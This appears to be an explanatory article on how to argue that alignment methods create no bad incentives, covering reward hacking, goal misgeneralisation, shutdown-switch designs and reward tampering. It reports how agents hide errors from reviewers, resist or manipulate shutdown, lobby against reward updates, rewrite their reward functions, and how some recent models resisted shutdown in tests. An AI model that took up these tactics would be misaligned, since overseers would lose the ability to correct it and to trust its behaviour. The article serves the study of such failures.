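# How to argue that an AI alignment method will not create bad incentives

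## What an incentive is and what the argument must show

An AI alignment method is any change that developers make to an AI system's objective, training or surroundings in the hope that it will behave as they intend. Examples include penalties for mistakes, human reviewers, monitoring software and off switches. Each also changes which behaviour works to the system's advantage. A reviewer who penalises mistakes gives a system reason to make fewer of them, but may also give it reason to hide those it still makes. Researchers who propose a method therefore often argue that it gives the system no reason to tamper, manipulate, hide or cheat. Judging such an argument requires knowing what an incentive is and what the argument must establish.

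### Objectives, policies and training

An agent is a system that chooses actions, and its policy is the rule by which it chooses, given what it has observed. The objective is the quantity that developers set the agent, or the process that trains it, to maximise, such as points in a game or ratings from users. Most outcomes depend partly on chance, so we compare policies by expected score, the average score over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, write this expected score, or value, of a policy π as V(π) = E[ΣU | π], where the U's are the quantities that the objective adds up. A policy is optimal when no other policy has a higher value.

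An agent has an incentive to do something if doing it raises its expected score. Incentives rarely appear in the objective. Everitt and colleagues describe them as secondary objectives that arise from the goal and the environment together. For example, an agent that plays the video game Pong has an incentive to send the ball where its opponent cannot reach it, although its objective includes only the score.

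Most agents of interest learn their policies. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a reward (a number that scores what it did), and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. For chatbots, the reward often comes from a reward model, a second program that estimates which answers people prefer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop in which the policy samples a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm updates the policy. This creates selection pressure toward higher-scoring policies, whether or not the system ever reasons about the score.

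### A fix that backfires

Suppose a company trains an assistant to handle customer complaints. The assistant earns a reward of 1 for each ticket it closes. The company cares about solved problems, so it hires a reviewer who reads a random 10% of the closed tickets, and the assistant loses 5 for each wrong closure she finds. If the assistant cannot solve a ticket, leaving it open earns 0. Closing it anyway earns 1 but loses 5 if the reviewer finds the error. If she finds it with probability q, the expected reward for a wrong closure is 1 − 5q.

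At q = 10%, that comes to 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, so the best policy closes unsolved tickets. The company responds by having the reviewer read 30%, which makes a wrong closure worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The fix works because 30% is well above the break-even rate of 20%.

It works as long as the assistant can only close a ticket or leave it open. Suppose the assistant can also disguise the error, perhaps by adding a note that the customer confirmed the solution. Suppose the reviewer then spots only one in ten of these errors in the tickets she reads. The chance of detection drops from 30% to 3%, so a disguised wrong closure is worth 1 − 0.15 = +0.85.

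One might object that disguise paid before the fix as well, and if disguise is free, it did. But suppose it takes effort worth 0.6 of a ticket:

| Share of tickets read | Leave open | Close wrongly, undisguised | Close wrongly, disguised at no cost | Close wrongly, disguised at a cost of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | +0.5 | +0.95 | +0.35 |
| 30% | 0 | −0.5 | +0.85 | +0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | −4 | +0.5 | −0.1 |

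Before the safety measure was introduced, the best policy made its errors openly, because a reward of +0.5 is higher than +0.35. The best policy now hides them, so the company still has wrongly closed tickets but has lost most of its ability to see them. This is a second-order effect, meaning an incentive or behaviour that the safety measure itself causes. Reading every ticket would remove the incentive to hide errors, but only where disguising them lowers the policy's reward.

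Economists who study law enforcement call this avoidance. In *Deterrence and avoidance*, Nussim and Tabbach (2009) showed that when offenders can spend effort on reducing the probability or size of their punishment, more enforcement or harsher punishment does not necessarily deter them. Tabbach and Nussim (2008), in *Controlling Avoidance*, had already noted the paradox that harsher punishment may induce more crime. Raising the fine from 5 to 10 does little at the ticket desk either, since a wrong closure with free disguise is still worth +0.7 when 30% of tickets are read.

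The example illustrates Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gaming means scoring well on the measure while defeating its purpose, and researchers call it reward hacking when the measure is a training reward. In the notation of the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), r\* is what developers actually want and r̃ is the proxy that training uses instead. Problems can arise wherever r̃ ranks outputs differently from r\*. The two usually rise together early in training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* summarises work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who kept optimising against an imperfect reward model and found that performance under a stronger reward model could eventually fall.

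Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart's law into four variants, which *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four can occur at the ticket desk. An assistant with many closures may have drawn easy tickets (regressional). A closure count far above any human's probably comes from behaviour for which the count never tracked solved problems (extremal). Closing a ticket does not in itself solve anything (causal). The disguised closure exploits the gap between closed tickets and solved problems (adversarial). The reviewer's penalty can fail in the same way, because it uses the wrong closures found as a measure of all wrong closures.

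### Three claims behind one phrase

"This method creates no bad incentive" can mean that the best policy for the objective gains nothing from the bad act, that training does not reinforce the act, or that the trained system does not want to do it. "Want" need not imply an inner life. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) count a goal as consistent with a model's behaviour if one can view that behaviour as performing the corresponding task well, whether or not the model represents the goal internally.

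The claim about the best policy can be true while the claim about training is false. In the earlier help desk example, the reviewer reads 30% of tickets and the assistant cannot disguise a wrong closure. A wrong closure loses 0.5 on average, but training responds to individual outcomes, and 70% of wrong closures earn +1. If the assistant makes three wrong closures in a short training run, the chance that the reviewer finds none of them is 0.7³, or about 34%. In those runs, training reinforces every wrong closure. Over a longer run, the average reward for a wrong closure should approach −0.5, but a rare act may never occur often enough for that.

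Training that never rewards bad behavior also doesn't guarantee that the trained system will behave well. Suppose the reviewer reads every ticket during training, so the system is never rewarded for closing one wrongly. If every customer who stopped replying happened to have a solved problem, the rule "close when the customer goes quiet" gets the same reward as "close when the problem is solved". After release, some customers go quiet because they have given up, and a system that learned the first rule closes their tickets too.

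This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines it as an agent keeping its capabilities in new conditions while pursuing the wrong goal. The standard example, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts, is a video-game agent that received reward if and only if it collected a coin. The coin was usually at the end of the level. When experimenters moved it, the agent ignored the coin and ran to the end.

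Shah and colleagues built a cleaner example. Their agent received a reward of 1 for each apple it collected and lost 1 when a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which gave no reward but destroyed a monster on contact. They trained the agent on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present, then ran it for 200 steps. After most of the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost identically to one trained on the full 200.

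*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (August 2025) gives a stranger example, in which GPT-4o-mini attempted coding problems that each came with one incorrect test. Only a program with a special case for that test could pass them all. With a system prompt urging it to pass anyway, the model cheated in 28% of its answers. The researchers discarded every cheating answer, checked the rest by hand, and trained the model on the honest answers with the urging removed from the prompt. Cheating on held-out problems rose significantly above the baseline. They think training on the honest answers also strengthened the reasoning that preceded them, which still dwelt on the tests. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them.

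The evidence is narrow. The dataset had 146 examples from one kind of coding task. Two models that already cheated a lot cheated less after the training, though the drop was smaller than under ordinary training on the same answers. The experimenters doubt that the mechanism explains cheating in frontier models. Still, the experiment establishes that rewarding only good outcomes does not guarantee that a method will avoid creating bad incentives.

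A model can learn bad behaviour that training never rewarded, and it can also fail to learn bad behaviour that training did reward. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* reports on the opposite swap of prompts, in which researchers generated answers under instructions that discouraged misbehaviour, then trained models as though the instructions had permitted it. The models learned less gaming from the same flawed training signals. The best policy still matters, because the better training becomes at finding high-scoring policies, the less we can rely on it to miss bad behaviour that scores well.

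### The form of the argument

The label "no-incentive argument" fits any argument for a conclusion of this form: for every policy that is best under this objective, in this model of the world, the bad act brings no gain. Write V_M(π) for the expected score of policy π in the model M. The conclusion then holds when

max V_M(π) over all policies = max V_M(π) over policies that never commit the act.

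In other words, the agent would do just as well if the act were banned. For the unsolvable ticket, with 30% of tickets read and no disguise available, both sides equal 0. If free disguise is available, the left side becomes 0.85 and the right side stays at 0, so the conclusion fails.

The equation allows ties. If the reviewer finds exactly 20% of wrong closures, closing an unsolved ticket is worth exactly 0, so the equation holds, but a best policy may still close every unsolved ticket. To rule out the act, one must prove the stronger claim that every policy that ever does it scores strictly less than the best policy.

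Either version is a universal negative that covers every best policy and every situation in M, while a test examines one trained system in a finite number of situations. A system that misbehaves in 1% of trials has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials without misbehaving, and even that figure holds only if later situations resemble the tested ones. A clean record may also mean only that this system never found the disguise, and the next one might find it.

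Behaviour under test can also be uninformative because systems with different motivations may act alike in training and then diverge in deployment. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes three such kinds of system: those that pursue reward for itself, those that pursue it as a step towards long-term power, and those that run on a patchwork of habits that happened to score well. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, focuses on the power-seeking kind, which would behave well on the tests that developers design to expose its motives. He estimated a roughly 25% chance that standard methods would produce such a system, assuming the system trained is coherently goal-directed, aware of its own situation and somewhat above human level. That is a personal estimate about future systems, but a testing programme has to allow for the possibility.

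A failed test can also mislead. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they paired it with a bot that took the wrong order, the agent followed that bot too and kept accumulating penalties, although it could observe its past reward. The agent had no incentive to do this, so its behaviour is evidence against the training but doesn't affect the analysis of the objective. Tests are useful for supplying facts that the argument assumes, such as how often a reviewer spots a disguised error.

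### What the argument takes for granted

Three premises connect a proof about best policies to a system in use. Each can be asked as a question about any proposed method, whether its defence is a short informal argument or part of a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting).

The model premise is that the formal description matches the real system and its surroundings. It failed in the ticket desk example because the description left out one option. We cannot avoid this premise by declining to build a model. In a post from their series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues argue that most types of incentive are impossible to infer without a causal model of the world. They also warn that the simplest analyses treat one decision at a time and hold everyone else's behaviour fixed. A real reviewer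 who learns about the disguises will start reading differently, which will change the values in the table.

The training premise is that the trained system behaves as the analysis of its objective predicts. Carlsmith distinguishes what training directly pressures a model to do from what it actually creates. A model trained to gather gold coins within ten minutes might learn to maximise gold coins over all time, and nothing that happens after the ten minutes would correct it. What a model learned before it was trained on the reward also matters. In *Countdown-Code*, models could either solve a maths problem or manipulate the program that checked the answer. When as little as 1% of the examples in an earlier stage of training showed cheating, the models learned to cheat, and the cheating resurfaced during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also rewarded cheating, so the result does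 not isolate the effect of the examples, but an analysis that starts from the reward would miss where the habit came from.

The coverage premise is that someone has listed and examined every bad incentive that matters. Work on side effects shows how hard that is. To get agents to complete tasks without needless disruption, researchers proposed penalizing them for changing the world relative to some baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) lists behaviors that poorly designed versions of this penalty encourage. One is interference, in which the agent blocks changes it did not cause. Another is offsetting, in which the agent finishes the task, collects the reward and then undoes the result to make the world resemble the baseline again.

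To address offsetting, designers can compare each state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the previous step onwards, rather than from the beginning. According to *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), this removes the incentive to offset, but in some environments both baselines can give the agent an incentive to do nothing at all. The paper also discusses an argument that offsetting is often desirable, because an agent that causes damage while pursuing its goal should repair it. Whoever lists the incentives must therefore also decide, case by case, which are bad.

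## An off switch the agent has no reason to resist

Shutdown is a good first test for a no-incentive argument because the bad act, stopping people from switching the agent off, is easy to name. An agent that maximises an expected score usually has a reason to do this, since it scores nothing more once it is off. Suppose finishing a task scores 10, people will press the switch with probability one half, and blocking the switch lowers the score by 1. The agent's expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 if it leaves the switch alone and 10 − 1 = 9 if it blocks it.

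A benevolent goal does not remove an agent's reason to resist an off switch. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that even an agent with a correctly specified goal of human welfare gains by making its overseers less likely to overrule it, provided it treats the goal as settled. It can do that without harming anyone. The incentive only matters when the agent would gain more from resisting than it would lose, and in the example a blocking cost above 5 would deter it.

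Developers could penalise tampering with the switch. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, reject this, because the agent would still gain from any way of influencing its programmers that the penalty's definition missed, and so would have reason to search for one. They wanted an agent with no reason to search. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures or report them, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds new systems. For the narrower problem of a shutdown button, they ask for a utility function (a function that scores outcomes) with five properties:

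- It gives the agent reason to shut down when someone presses the button.
- It gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
- It gives the agent no reason to cause a press.
- It gives the agent reason to build other agents only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it has the agent pursue its normal task.

### Paying the agent for a press

The obvious approach, a fixed reward c for shutting down after a press, creates a bad incentive if c is too low or too high. Leaving the switch alone is worth 5 + 0.5c, so the agent still blocks it if c is below 8. Suppose the agent can also force a press by giving up 1 unit of reward. Forcing a press then earns c − 1, which is more than 5 + 0.5c if c is above 12. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent unable to reach its own button might deliberately cause harm so that the programmers press it.

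Any reward between 8 and 12 works, but the range narrows as the agent loses less by manipulation. If it loses only 0.1, the range is 9.8 to 10.2. The range also shifts when the agent's prospects change. If luck makes the task worth 30, a reward of 10 no longer stops the agent from blocking the switch.

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) proposed a correction that changes with the agent's prospects. He imagined an AI wired to explosives, with a guard at the detonator. If the AI values being blown up exactly as much as defecting successfully, it has no reason to seize the detonator before it defects.

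Soares and colleagues put a variation of this into a model with three steps. The agent takes an action a, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and takes a final action. Let U_N score the normal task and U_S score how well the agent shuts down. The combined utility is

U = U_N if nobody presses the button,

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does,

where f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

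The first part of f pays the agent what it would have expected without a press. The second part takes away what it expects to earn by shutting down, so that a press is not attractive either. After a press, the agent's expected utility is E[U_S | press, a] + f(a), which simplifies to E[U_N | no press, a]. That is also its expected utility without a press. If p is the probability of a press, then

E[U | a] = p × E[U_N | no press, a] + (1 − p) × E[U_N | no press, a] = E[U_N | no press, a].

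Because p drops out, the agent will not give up any task value to change the chance of a press. It also shuts down properly after a press, because f does not depend on the final action, so that action can improve only U_S.

In the example, shutting down scores 0 in itself, so the compensation is 10:

| Agent's choice | Without compensation | With compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 5 | 10 |
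| Block the switch at a cost of 1 | 9 | 9 |

### What the compensation fails to secure

Now suppose the switch is broken. Repairing it yields 9.9 and leaving it broken yields 10, so the agent never repairs it. If the switch contains a part worth 0.1 to the task, removing the part yields 10.1, so the agent takes the switch apart. The proof shows only that the agent won't sacrifice task value to resist shutdown, so it doesn't rule out resistance that helps with the task.

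Harsher penalties for a bad shutdown do not help, because the compensation f cancels them. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent on a construction project that writes the software for its heavy machinery. Suppose that making the machines obey a shutdown command lowers the agent's utility by 0.1, and that U_S is −1,000 if they keep running after a press. With obedient machines, f is 9.9 and a press is worth 9.9. With disobedient machines, f is 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, so a press is worth −1,000 + 1,010 = 10. The agent therefore does better by 0.1 if the machines ignore the command.

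The agent ends up maximising E[U_N | no press, a], which is also what it would maximise if it believed that nobody would ever press the button. The agent can exploit the condition "no press". In the paper's example, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so just watching the toss has an expected value of 5. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses its own button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected task value given no press is 10. The agent builds the arm because the compensation gives it that amount after tails as well. By the same logic, if people would shut the agent down after an outcome with high U_N, the agent has reason to change those people.

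The theorem is still correct, but it covers actions that sacrifice task value to shift the probability of a press, whereas the arm changes which outcomes coincide with a press. The coverage premise fails because the proof defined manipulation more narrowly than the requirement it was supposed to meet. Soares and colleagues identified this gap. They thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical outcomes might stop the agent from building the arm, but they considered the neglected switch harder to fix, because the refund is central to how the method balances the two cases. Even U_S is hard to write down. An agent halfway through putting up a building could endanger people if it dropped its machinery at once, but dismantling everything first might take days.

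### Holtman's safety layer

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) extended the method from a single press to repeated corrections over the agent's lifetime. People can upload a new reward function through an input terminal at any time, including one that makes the agent switch itself off. The agent maximises a fixed outer reward, which gives whatever reward the current uploaded function gives. When people replace an old function with a new one, the outer reward adds a balancing term, V_old − V_new. V_old is the total future reward an agent could expect if it kept optimising the old function, and V_new is the same quantity for the new function.

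Holtman proved that the agent always acts as it would if the current function were never going to change, and that its choices do not depend on who or what controls the terminal's future signals. Both results assume a terminal that works as specified. The second also assumes that the signal inside the agent's computing core affects the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. Holtman admits that this condition is hard to relate to physical hardware, and that this raises doubts about whether anyone could build an agent that cleanly matches the model.

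Holtman tested the design in a simulated car factory. The agent starts with a function that gives 2 points for a petrol car and 1 for an electric one. After its sixth action, the people upload a function that subtracts 2 points for each petrol car. At each step, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and use the remaining resources to lobby to delay the update. Without the balancing term, the agent lobbies whenever lobbying has any effect, and with enough influence it prevents the update permanently. With the balancing term, it does not lobby at any of the eight levels of influence he simulated.

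Holtman then made the simulated people slightly more realistic. If they see the factory still building petrol cars after the update, they conclude that the terminal is faulty and disable the petrol equipment by force, normally three steps later. The agent would obey the update, so this never happens. But the first property means that it plans as if it will go on building petrol cars whatever people upload. Under that assumption people would attack the equipment, so the agent has a reason to delay the update, which would also delay the attack. When each act of lobbying delays the update by 0.4 to 0.8 of a time step, the agent lobbies, even though both proved properties hold. It does not lobby in the simulations with weaker influence or with influence of 1.0 and above. Holtman finds it encouraging that greater power removes the incentive, but he saw this pattern in only one toy world.

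In another variation, just before the update, the agent stops production to install extra petrol equipment that it never uses. Holtman calls this bureaucratic blindness and compares it to a government agency that keeps granting subsidies under a discredited policy until the policy changes. The blindness helps keep people in charge, because an agent that plans as if its orders were permanent has less reason to interfere with those who might change them. It also makes the agent skip maintenance on the electric equipment, which then breaks. Holtman restores the maintenance by adding a penalty to the uploaded reward function, so whoever writes that function has to keep the agent adaptable.

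### Deferring because the human may know better

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would gain from being switched off, rather than merely losing nothing, as an indifferent agent does. The paper describes a robot that tries to maximise value for a human but is unsure what she values. The robot is considering an action worth U to her. It can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to switch it off.

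A rational human allows the action exactly when U is at least 0, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is at least max(E[U], 0), the value of the better alternative, and it is more if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Suppose the robot believes the action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4. Waiting is worth 8, because the human stops the action when it would do harm.

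The robot gains from waiting only because her decision carries information about U. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting could at best tie with the robot's other options, which is the result indifference gives. If she chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, so the robot defers only while e is below one third. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good expects 9.7 from acting at once and 9.9 − 10.1e from waiting, so it overrides anyone who errs more than about 2% of the time.

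Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the general trade-off for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². If π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(correction).

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's choices track U. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if her corrections were random. In some cases we want the second term to be larger. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

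Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants makes it more deferential but less useful, and the loss of usefulness is greater when it has more actions to choose from. The model also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult them, and then decide for itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lets the human first send the robot information about her preferences. In that version, a robot facing a fully rational human still never disables the switch, but a robot facing a less rational human defers only if it is uncertain.

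### When the robot is wrong about the human

The robot in the off-switch game may be unsure what the human values, but it has to give the human's true values some probability. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when it does not. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a robot learns what a human wants from her behaviour. Carey's robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. There is a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error, so that the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead.

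The faulty robot prefers the risky action for either value of θ, so nothing the human tells it about θ can change its choice, and it has no incentive to obey if she orders it to shut down. In the 5% of cases where the error coincides with θ = 1, she loses 50. These losses lower her expected value by 2.5, and no outcome is worth more than 2, so none of her strategies has a positive expected value.

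Carey compares this with a robot whose code forces it to obey a shutdown order regardless of what it has calculated. The human can now recommend the safe action and shut the robot down if it ignores her, which gives an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the robot can avoid situations where she can press the button, the faulty version does so. A simple form of utility indifference prevents this when the detour slightly lowers the robot's utility, but not when it slightly raises that utility.

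Testing the robot's model of the human first may not reveal the fault. Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot obey orders for a trial period and keep obeying if its model failed to predict those orders. Carey describes a robot that cannot tell a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. It would count every order as correctly predicted, pass the trial, and then do the wrong thing indefinitely.

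According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), researchers have debated whether a robot should ignore a shutdown command from a human who is likely to be mistaken. The answer depends on the purpose of the switch. If it is the last resort after everything else has failed, the robot's obedience should not depend on its model of the human, since that model may be what failed. Carey therefore recommended a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately. The robot should have no incentive to remove it and a small incentive to keep it. He thought such a system could be built within the CIRL framework but did not build one.

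Carey (2024) returns to the problem in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, using causal diagrams. He shows that a system will not harm its overseer if the system is obedient and cautious and the overseer is vigilant. The last condition concerns the human, so no change to the system's objective can satisfy it.

### Newer constructions

The philosopher Elliott Thornley looked for the assumptions that make shutdown difficult so that he could give one up. In *The shutdown problem*, he describes the task as designing a useful agent that will leave its shutdown button operational and under human control. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out one of Thornley's theorems, which concerns an agent that can raise the chance that the button is pressed, lower it or leave it alone. The theorem rests on six assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are transitive,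 that it plans ahead by predicting its own later choices, and that it does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the button. Such an agent reliably prevents the press if it prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one, and reliably causes the press if it has the opposite preference.

A safe agent of this kind must therefore lack a preference between the two. Utility indifference achieves this by giving them equal utility, but improving either one by just 0.1 breaks the tie. Thornley instead uses a preferential gap, in which the agent has no preference between two options even after one improves slightly. For example, someone who cannot rank a career in law against one in music probably still can't if the law firm offers another £100 a year.

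Thornley proposes that the agent have preferences only between histories of the same length. In the first example, paying 1 to block the switch makes the outcome worse at any given length, and the agent does not count a longer run as compensation. Clark acknowledges that his argument does not apply to such an agent, because he assumes the agent can rank every pair of outcomes.

Thorstad describes an experiment in which Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents this way. The agents collected coins in small grid worlds and could press a button to postpone the end of the game. The training rewarded neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is highest when the agent makes every available game length equally likely. Usefulness compares the coins the agent collected with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The agents scored close to the maximum on both.

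Thorstad objects to how much reward a neutral agent gives up. If a short game yields one coin and a long game yields two, an ordinary agent plays the long game and gets two, while a neutral agent picks each half the time and averages 1.5. If the long game yields 100 coins, the neutral agent averages 50.5, and the gap grows without limit as the long game's yield rises. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the everyday meaning. The neutral agent also postpones the end half the time when it gives up nothing by doing so. An argument that it will not resist shutdown must therefore assume that resisting would require it to give something up. The argument must also assume that training can instil such preferences in systems far more complex than these.

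Thorstad also doubts that Thornley's theorem shows that shutdown is hard in the cases that matter most. An urgent request to stop is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, so an agent that cares about human wishes may prefer shutdown once it hears the request. This argument resembles the one from the off-switch game, and it fails in the same way if the agent misreads what people want.

The experiments Thorstad reviews give some support to the view that clear requests reduce resistance to shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues had thirteen models solve maths problems, and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated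 resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to comply. But little was at stake in the task, and an agent that stops when asked may still have an incentive to prevent anyone from asking.

Another group of proposals ranks obedience above every other goal. On an ordinary utility scale, a large enough task reward can outweigh any finite penalty for disobedience. *The Law of Stop* (2026) summarises a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that designers must therefore give the stop command lexical priority, so that no amount of task reward can justify disobeying it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining uncertainty and preferential gaps with a utility scale of this kind, on which one value can be infinitely larger than another.

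Lexical priority assumes that the agent's surroundings can cope with a sudden stop, which the half-finished building could not. Giving the same priority to keeping the switch working would also be risky. Soares and colleagues warned that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour at all costs might spend valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

Conitzer goes furthest by proposing an AI system whose main goal is to be switched off. Such a system has no reason to resist being switched off, but according to *The Law of Stop*, the guarantee holds only if developers stop building stronger AI as soon as the system shuts itself down.

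## Stopping an agent from tampering with its reward

An agent with no reason to resist its off switch may still have one to interfere with whatever computes its reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this reward tampering and distinguish it from gaming, in which the agent leaves the reward function alone and finds behaviour that it scores too generously. In a well-known case from 1954, rats kept pressing a button that stimulated an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre, and forgot to eat and sleep. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score.

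Developers can isolate or encrypt the reward computation, but Everitt and colleagues expect sufficiently capable agents to find ways around most defences. Everitt's group looks for designs in which the agent gains nothing by tampering, and uses diagrams to check whether a design meets this condition.

### Drawing the decision

A causal influence diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Square decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, diamond-shaped utility nodes for the quantities whose sum it maximises, and round chance nodes for everything else. An arrow from one node to a chance or utility node means that the first may causally affect the second. An arrow from a node to a decision node means that the agent knows the first node's value when it makes that decision.

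*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) draws such a diagram for a system that recommends posts. The decision is which posts to show, and the utility is the number of clicks. Arrows run from the posts to the clicks, from the posts to the user's later opinions, and from those opinions to the clicks. The user's original opinions also shape her later ones, and the system uses a model of the original opinions to choose posts.

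The paper defines several relations between an agent and a variable X. X has value of control if the agent could score more by deciding how X is set:

max E[U] over policies < max E[U_g] over policies and rules g,

where U is total utility and g is any new rule for setting X. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, point out that this includes things the agent has no means of affecting. A chess program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to bring that about.

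An instrumental control incentive requires that the agent can influence X and that its score depends on that influence. Everitt and colleagues, in their series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, explain this by imagining two copies of the agent's decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy alone would change the expected score, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X. Formally, for every optimal policy there must be some alternative decision d such that

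E[U_{X_d} | observations] ≠ E[U | observations],

where U_{X_d} is the utility when X takes the value it would have had under d and everything else follows the actual decision.

Suppose a user with her original opinions would click on 50% of calm posts and 40% of polarising ones. After a run of polarising posts hardens her opinions, she clicks on 70% of polarising posts. The policy that gets the most clicks therefore shows her polarising posts. We can test for the incentive by keeping those posts but giving her the opinions she would have had after calm ones. The click rate drops from 70% to 40%, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on her opinions.

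A response incentive concerns influence in the other direction, from X to the decision. It exists if, under every optimal policy, changing X would change the decision in at least some circumstances. Developers want an agent to have a response incentive on a shutdown command. Carey's robot with the sign error had no response incentive on the human's messages.

Sometimes a response incentive is unwelcome. In another example from *Agent Incentives*, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. By assumption, race affects which school a student attends and the school affects grades, but gender does not affect grades. The best predictor therefore responds to race through the school, even though it isn't told the applicant's race. It has no incentive to respond to gender. Withholding the school from the predictor removes the response incentive on race.

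### What a missing path proves

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if one can follow the arrows from the decision to X and on to a utility node.

The criterion is sound, meaning that if there is no such path, there is no such incentive. If no path leads from the decision to X, changing the decision does not change X. If no path leads from X to the utility, changing X does not change the utility. In either case, U_{X_d} equals U. This holds for any probabilities and payoffs that fit the diagram, so a missing path rules out the incentive in all of them, without computing the best policy.

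The criterion is also complete, which means that whenever the path exists, the incentive arises under some set of probabilities and payoffs that fits the diagram, though not necessarily under those of the actual system. For example, if the user clicked on 40% of polarising posts whether or not her opinions had hardened, the designers could draw the same diagram, but the system would have no incentive to harden her opinions. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive, but it can't prove that one exists or show how strong it is.

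To test for a response incentive on X, we first delete the arrows into the decision from any observation that cannot help the agent score more. The incentive is possible only if a path from X to the decision remains.

These criteria help designers decide which arrow to remove. *Agent Incentives* proposes rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. Her later opinions then have no path to the utility. In the example, calm posts score 50 and polarising posts score 40, so the system shows calm ones.

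### An agent that can rewrite its reward function

Everitt and colleagues apply the method to a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. One number sets the reward for each rock in that area, and another sets the reward for each diamond. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks instead. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the numbers to +1 per diamond and −1 per rock. The agent can also switch either number between +1 and −1 by stepping on that number's tile.

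In the diagram, the intended path is

first action → next state of the grid → reward.

The agent moves objects, and the reward depends on where they end up. But there is a second path:

first action → next reward function → reward.

Because of this path, the criterion cannot rule out tampering, and in this grid the incentive does exist. Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond. Under the correct function, the agent can earn at most 1 per step, by having only the diamond in the goal area. The best policy is therefore to set both numbers to +1 and gather everything, which earns 3 per step.

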